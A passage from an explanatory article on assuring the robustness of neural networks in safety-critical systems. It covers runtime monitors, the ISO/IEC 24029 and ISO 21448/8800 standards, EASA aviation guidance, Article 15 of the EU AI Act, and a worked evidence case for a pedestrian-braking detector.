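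Three runs per combination are too few to show that a car is safe from an attack. Even an attack that works 63 per cent of the time would fail in all three runs about one time in twenty. The researchers also drove at only 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunshine. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure counts all sales of the five brands, but the researchers tested only four of those brands, with one model from each.

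The study shows that an attack's success rate on an isolated network is a poor estimate of its success rate against a whole car. It does not certify that the cars are robust, and the two successful attacks worked every time on a vehicle from a popular brand.

### Matching certificates with field failures

NHTSA's summaries of the FSD investigation mention no robustness certificate, and the makers of the sign-recognition systems do not release their networks. These cases therefore cannot show whether certified networks fail less often in use. A direct test would need, for the same network, a certificate, the exact input regions it covers, the software version, the distance or time in operation, and the stored input for every known failure.

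With such a record, engineers could sort the failures by cause. If a failing input lay inside a certified region and the deployed program matched the verified one, the certificate would be wrong and engineers would need a better verifier. If nearly all failures lay outside the certified regions, the certificates could all be valid and still have prevented few accidents, so engineers would need better regions or nominal inputs.

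Even this record would not show how many failures the certificate had prevented. Finding that out would require comparing the network with a similar uncertified one used in similar conditions. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much safer a car becomes when certified accuracy rises from, say, 60 to 66 per cent.

### Runtime monitoring

A runtime monitor checks a network while it is in use and triggers a safe response when it detects a likely error. The network's own confidence scores are not enough to detect errors, because networks can be wrong with high confidence. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes monitors built into the network from external ones, which observe its inputs, internal values or outputs.

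Many monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data. A simple version measures the distance to the nearest training example and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. Ferreira and colleagues warn that unusual inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. Suppose a monitor for the two-input network raises an alarm whenever an input is more than 1 away from $(1, 0.5)$. It would reject $(5, 3)$, where the network gives the correct class a margin of 5.9, and accept $(1, 0.04)$, which the network misclassifies. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong outputs.

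Another method is to run the network on several slightly changed copies of the input and raise an alarm if the answers differ. At $(1, 0.04)$, where the network is wrong, random changes of up to 0.02 move a quarter of the copies across the decision boundary, so the answers for ten copies differ about 94 per cent of the time. At $(1, 0.06)$ the network is right, but the answers differ just as often and cause false alarms. At $(1, 0)$ every copy gets the same wrong answer, so the monitor raises no alarm. The method detects errors near a decision boundary but misses those that persist when the input changes slightly, such as a scooter that the network always classifies as a pedestrian.

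Randomized smoothing includes a check of this kind, because the smoothed classifier gives no answer when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues measured how often this happens, but their rates combine useful rejections with false alarms, since the classifier also rejects some images on which its leading answer is correct.

Two rates describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that do. Suppose a network processes 30 images a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong, and its monitor has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. In an hour the network makes about 11 errors. The monitor detects about ten of them but also raises about 1,080 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. Requiring alarms on several images in a row reduces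 false alarms but delays the response.

The fallback has to suit the cause of the alarm. A second sensor can take over if a camera fails, but a second camera connected to the same network will not help if a dog runs into the road and the network has no category for dogs. On a mobile robot, a simple fallback controller can measure the distance to the nearest obstacle by laser, compare it with the braking distance, and stop the robot in time. A car that stopped fully for every object would be hard to use, but deciding which objects are pedestrians again requires a neural network.

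If the fallback is a human driver, the warning must leave enough time to react and brake. At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres a second. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² travels about 109 metres before the car stops. To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle, the driver therefore needs a warning at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach it. Test results count a warning immediately before impact as a detection, even though it comes too late to prevent the crash.

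The driver also has to be attentive, which Tesla monitors with a cabin camera. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, this monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. When light is poor both outside and inside the car, FSD could therefore be impaired while the camera is not monitoring the driver, who is its fallback.

A monitor needs evidence of its own because it may fail on the same inputs as the network, as the channels of the freight-train detector may. If fog causes most of the network's errors and also stops the monitor from working, the monitor will miss most of the errors. Tesla's degradation detector and its driving software both depend on the car's cameras. A radar-based monitor would share fewer of the software's weaknesses, but it could not recognise that a traffic light had changed.

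Measuring a monitor's detection rate takes a lot of data. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor detects at least 99 per cent of errors, an assessor needs 299 independent errors, all of them detected. If the network makes one error in 10,000 images, that means labelling about three million independent images. Assessors can collect errors faster by adding artificial fog to images, but the result may not hold for real fog.

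The nine crashes in NHTSA's investigation cannot be used to estimate how often the detector warns drivers in time. NHTSA selected cases in which a crash had occurred, so occasions when the warning came early enough are missing. To estimate the rate, Tesla would have to search its driving records for poor visibility, whether or not a crash followed, and count the timely warnings.

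## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

Before a product with a neural network goes into service, its maker usually has to persuade someone else, such as an aviation authority, a vehicle approval body or a customer's safety assessor, that the network is robust enough. Laws bind the maker directly. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them, but makers follow them because assessors know them. Drafts are not binding, though a team that expects to apply for approval in three years may already be designing for them.

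Hardly any of these documents gives a figure for how robust a network must be. They set out what a claim must contain and leave most of the content to the applicant, the organisation seeking approval.

### Proofs: ISO/IEC 24029-2

The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks has three parts. Part 1, a technical report (ISO, 2021), gives an overview of methods. Part 2, a full but voluntary standard (ISO, 2023), covers formal methods. In these documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

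An assessor who claims stability must define at least the input values covered, the possible outputs and the expected stability property. For sensitivity, the assessor must define the domain and the thresholds. The claim "Our traffic-light reader is robust to noise" defines none of these. An acceptable stability claim might be that, for every image within 2 brightness steps per pixel of 500 listed pictures of red lights, the network chooses red from the classes red, yellow and green. The assessor must also know the right answer beforehand, from the developer or another source such as a simulation.

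Part 2 allows assessors to use either criterion to compare networks, but only if the networks perform the same task and the criterion covers the same domain and proves the same objective. Bosman and colleagues compared two digit classifiers, testing each only on the images it classified correctly. The two sets of images could therefore differ slightly, and a strict comparison would use only the images that both networks classify correctly.

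The three conditions omit the verifier and its time limit, even though these can decide the result. In the experiments by Melis and colleagues, the verifier could prove almost nothing about the networks that did better under attack. An assessor who compares two networks should therefore report timeouts separately from counterexamples.

### Sampling and stress tests: the draft of Part 3

Part 3 covers statistical methods. Its December 2025 text is a Draft International Standard and may still change. ISO scheduled voting on the draft to close on 28 April 2026, and in June its catalogue still listed the document as under development at the draft stage.

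The draft describes two ways to compile the list of perturbations. The top-down route starts from the intended domain and divides it into parts. For a self-driving car, these would be weather, lighting and road conditions, each of which engineers would divide further. The bottom-up route starts from known failures, such as those in field reports, and adds kinds of perturbation missing from the list. ISO recommends the top-down route at the start of a project, when there are no failures to study, and expects engineers to adjust the list during development. A top-down list could easily omit electric scooters, for example, and the bottom-up route might not add them until a car had misjudged one.

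Engineers must also set and justify a threshold before the assessment. If they have none when the project starts, they must set one during development from a baseline measurement. The draft allows engineers to use some methods to decide whether a network passes and recommends others only for comparing models.

| Method | What the assessor measures | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | accuracy in normal conditions minus accuracy in changed ones | pass if the drop is below the threshold |
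| Direct test | share of test cases with a wrong response to a perturbation | pass if the share is below the threshold |
| Reliability engineering | probability that the network violates the property | pass if the probability is below a critical value |
| Separability | estimated size of the smallest perturbation that changes a decision | comparison only |
| Curvature | how strongly the network's outputs curve | comparison only |

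The restriction on the last two measures, separability and curvature, is sensible. The draft's separability method samples slopes around an input and extrapolates from them to estimate the steepest one. If the samples miss a steep spot, a counterexample may be closer to the input than estimated. Curvature has no unit that an engineer could relate to camera noise or fog.

Fixing the threshold first stops a team from declaring a result acceptable after seeing it, but the pass rules leave two gaps. With a permitted drop of 2 percentage points, a network that falls from 60 to 59 per cent passes and one that falls from 99 to 96 per cent fails, although the second is far more accurate in both conditions. The applicant therefore needs a separate requirement for accuracy. The rule for direct tests also compares the measured failure rate with the threshold without requiring a confidence level, so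 a network that passes every test meets any threshold, however few tests were run.

The draft also requires assessors to test perturbations separately where possible and in meaningful combinations, such as rain at night. They should repeat the assessment if the network moves to hardware with different arithmetic. Once the system is in use, its operator must regularly collect representative data and check the network against the original thresholds, more often if the risk is higher.

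### A worked process: Confiance.ai

Confiance.ai, a French research programme with industrial and academic partners, has turned this kind of testing into a step-by-step process. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes the steps. The requirement must first state the largest tolerable change in the network's behaviour for a given intensity of perturbation. An engineer then collects the details of the task, the data and the perturbation, selects a test tool, applies the perturbation to the test data and compares the results with those on the unaltered data.

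Suppose a network that inspects welds may lose at most 2 points of accuracy when the light varies by 20 per cent. If it loses 1.5 points, it meets the requirement. If it loses 15 points, the engineer reports the failure and stops, because further tests are not worthwhile. If it loses 2.3 points, the engineer can reduce the variation until the loss is within the limit, say to 15 per cent, or keep reducing it almost to zero to see how the loss changes with the variation.

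The network has still failed at the original 20 per cent, so the factory can use it only if somebody shows that the light there never varies by more than 15 per cent, perhaps after installing better lamps. A report that gave only the 15 per cent figure would hide that failure. The process also does not define the boundary between a slight excess and a large one, so a team should set it before the test as well.

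Awadid and Robert describe a separate route that uses formal verification, which depends on whether a suitable verifier exists for the network, how many dimensions the data have and whether the assessor accepts formal proofs. Partners tried the sampling process on weld inspection, demand forecasting and industrial visual inspection. The results are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often the process detected a network that would have failed in use.

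### Aviation

EASA, the European aviation safety agency, bases its approach on learning assurance, its counterpart to the development process it requires for conventional software. Its guidance, a concept paper whose second issue dates from March 2024, is not law. Christensen and colleagues summarise the paper's objectives for the trained model as quantifiable limits on how much worse the model may perform on new data, verification against a formal specification, and evidence that its behaviour is stable and robust across the whole operational design domain, including edge and corner cases.

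The operational design domain describes the conditions in which the network must work as expected. It is also the framework for selecting the training data, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). An error in the domain therefore affects both the network and the evidence used to assess it. For example, engineers who leave dusk out of the domain will probably not collect dusk images for training or testing. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) notes that EASA specifies properties of the domain but gives developers no guidance on what format to use when defining it.

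Christensen and colleagues point out that statistical testing alone cannot meet these objectives, because no finite set of tests establishes correct behaviour on every input. For a camera network, local proofs cannot meet them either. Read literally, the objectives suit collision-avoidance networks with a few physical inputs much better than camera networks. Engineers have still shown that some networks, including one that classifies runway signs, can fit the conventional process up to development assurance level C. These levels run from E, for functions with no effect on safety, to A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

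Binding rules are still in preparation. EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026), contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation.

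The first proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. For advanced automation, in which people have little or no part in real time, EASA so far has only a draft third issue of the concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). An unmanned aircraft that follows collision-avoidance advice without human intervention would probably count as advanced automation.

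EASA also explains when an organisation must qualify an AI-based tool, meaning show that the tool is dependable. It may not need to if somebody fully and independently verifies the tool's output. An organisation that relies on the output in safety-related work without that check should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The same principle would suit neural network verifiers, whether or not they use AI. A team could either show that a large verifier is dependable or have a small, separate program check each of its proofs.

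SAE ARP6983, numbered ED-324 in Europe, is meant to fill in the engineering process. The American standards body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it together. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still called it forthcoming, under its earlier number AS6983. It is a recommended practice, so an applicant could rely on it only once an authority accepted it as a means of compliance.

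Researchers have drafted an argument for ACAS Xu that links each piece of evidence to the document's objectives. The specification is the original table of advisories, so a Safety Net, which agrees with the table by design, passes a complete check. Camera-based systems have no equivalent table to use as a specification.

### Road vehicles and functional safety

Carmakers have long used ISO 26262 for hazards caused by component malfunctions. But a camera and its software may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which arise from the limits of a function or gaps in its specification. It calls the circumstances that expose these limits triggering conditions, and it sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers try to make known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover unknown ones, so that the risk from both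 is acceptably small.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it derive the AI component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, manage the data as part of the safety work, and argue that the evidence meets the requirements. It classes a network's lack of robustness as an insufficiency that a triggering condition can expose. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues when industry needs guidance before a full standard is ready. It is voluntary and does not set a single perturbation size or error rate for all detectors.

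The ISO/IEC 22440 series, also voluntary, covers AI in functional safety more generally, including machinery and industrial plants. ISO and IEC planned it as a set of technical specifications with requirements, guidance and examples, building on their 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. That report divides AI components into those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need additional measures, and those for which no adequate measures are known. Most perception networks would need at least additional measures, such as a simpler safety function that limits what the network can do.

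### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial examples. The article does not specify what size of perturbation to consider or how many failures are acceptable. Much of this detail will depend on harmonised European standards. If a provider follows one that the EU has formally listed, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

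The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the uses the Act lists, such as safety components in road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Article 15 does not apply directly to most cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves them to the laws for their sectors. The EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. For example, EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

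### Evidence for an emergency-braking detector

None of these documents relies on a single test to support the whole claim. Suppose a neural network has to detect pedestrians in a car's path from camera images so that the car can brake. The carmaker allows at most one missed pedestrian in 10 million hours of driving. If a pedestrian is in the path once in 1,000 hours on average, the network may miss at most one in 10,000 of them. The assessor gathers four kinds of evidence, described below with invented results.

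| Evidence | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Local proof | proved for 1,500 of 2,000 randomly chosen images, for changes of up to 2 brightness steps per pixel | changes of this size cannot cause a miss on these 1,500 images |
| Sampling estimate | no misses in 2,995 independent encounters from the intended domain | with 95% confidence, the network misses fewer than one such pedestrian in 1,000 |
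| Stress test | artificial fog costs less than the permitted 2 points at a visibility of 150 metres, but more at 100 metres | the network meets its limit at 150 metres in this kind of fog and needs a fallback at 100 |
| Field monitoring | no misses in 10 million hours, with the detector running but disconnected from the brakes | with 95% confidence, this software version misses fewer than three pedestrians in 10 million hours |

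The assessor chose the 2,000 images at random, so the proofs also show, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 73 per cent of images from the same source have the proved property. But the proofs do not reduce the number of encounters needed for the sampling estimate, because a pedestrian may be hard to see for reasons other than noise.

The sampling estimate is ten times too weak to meet the carmaker's limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters. Meeting it would take about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss, or about 30 million hours of driving on public roads. The same calculation applies to field monitoring, which also counts only the misses that somebody notices. If monitoring notices only half of them, the upper limit it can establish on the miss rate doubles to six in 10 million hours.

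Adding a radar could close the gap if the radar detects at least 90 per cent of the pedestrians that the camera misses. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the assessor needs 29 independent camera misses, all detected by the radar. The sampling test produced no misses. The stress test can produce many, but they occur in fog, and the radar may do worse on pedestrians whom the camera misses for other reasons. Combining claims also lowers confidence, because two claims that each hold with 95 per cent confidence are guaranteed to hold together with only 90 per cent confidence.

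In ISO 21448's terms, the first three kinds of evidence deal mainly with known conditions, and field monitoring can reveal unknown ones. For example, if monitoring shows that the network missed a pedestrian because they were carrying a large mirror, engineers add that condition to the stress test and collect new images.

None of the four supports the claim that the detector recognises every pedestrian in every condition it may meet, which is the requirement over the full functional set. The assessor can argue only that the remaining risk is small enough, and must then make a similar argument for false alarms, because a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind.

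### Who should choose the region and the threshold

The carmaker in this example chose the 2 brightness steps, the 2 points and the tolerable rate. Most of the documents permit this. Under the draft of Part 3, the organisation that carries out the assessment sets the threshold, which depends on the task, domain, use case and existing good practice.

Leaving the choice to the applicant has practical advantages. The applicant knows how noisy its camera is and how the rest of the car reacts to an error. A single radius of 8/255 for all systems would be too strict for one sensor and too lax for another. A fixed public test also loses its value once developers train for it, as has happened with tests of common image corruptions.

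However, the applicant benefits from a lenient choice of radius, while other road users bear the risk. The choice can also decide the result. In the study of random seeds, a slightly larger radius removed most of the proofs. Fixing the radius before the official test gives little protection if the developer has already tried several in private. If every applicant uses its own region, a regulator also cannot compare two products.

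A regulator could set the threshold and leave the applicant to define the perturbation region. Aviation authorities already set the tolerable probability of a catastrophic failure on a large aeroplane, about one in a billion flight hours, and let the applicant show how the design achieves it. For detectors, a regulator could set the tolerable rate of dangerous misses and the conditions the product must handle, such as rain at night. The applicant would then derive the perturbation region from measurements of its own sensor and publish the derivation. The regulator would still need to be able to judge that derivation. EASA suggests that authorities ask what expertise and test evidence they need, and which material may need independent assessment.

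An independent assessor could also keep some test data secret. The data have to come from the applicant, because recordings from another camera may not represent the product. The applicant could hand over its recordings before training starts, and the assessor could permanently withhold a random part of them from the developers.
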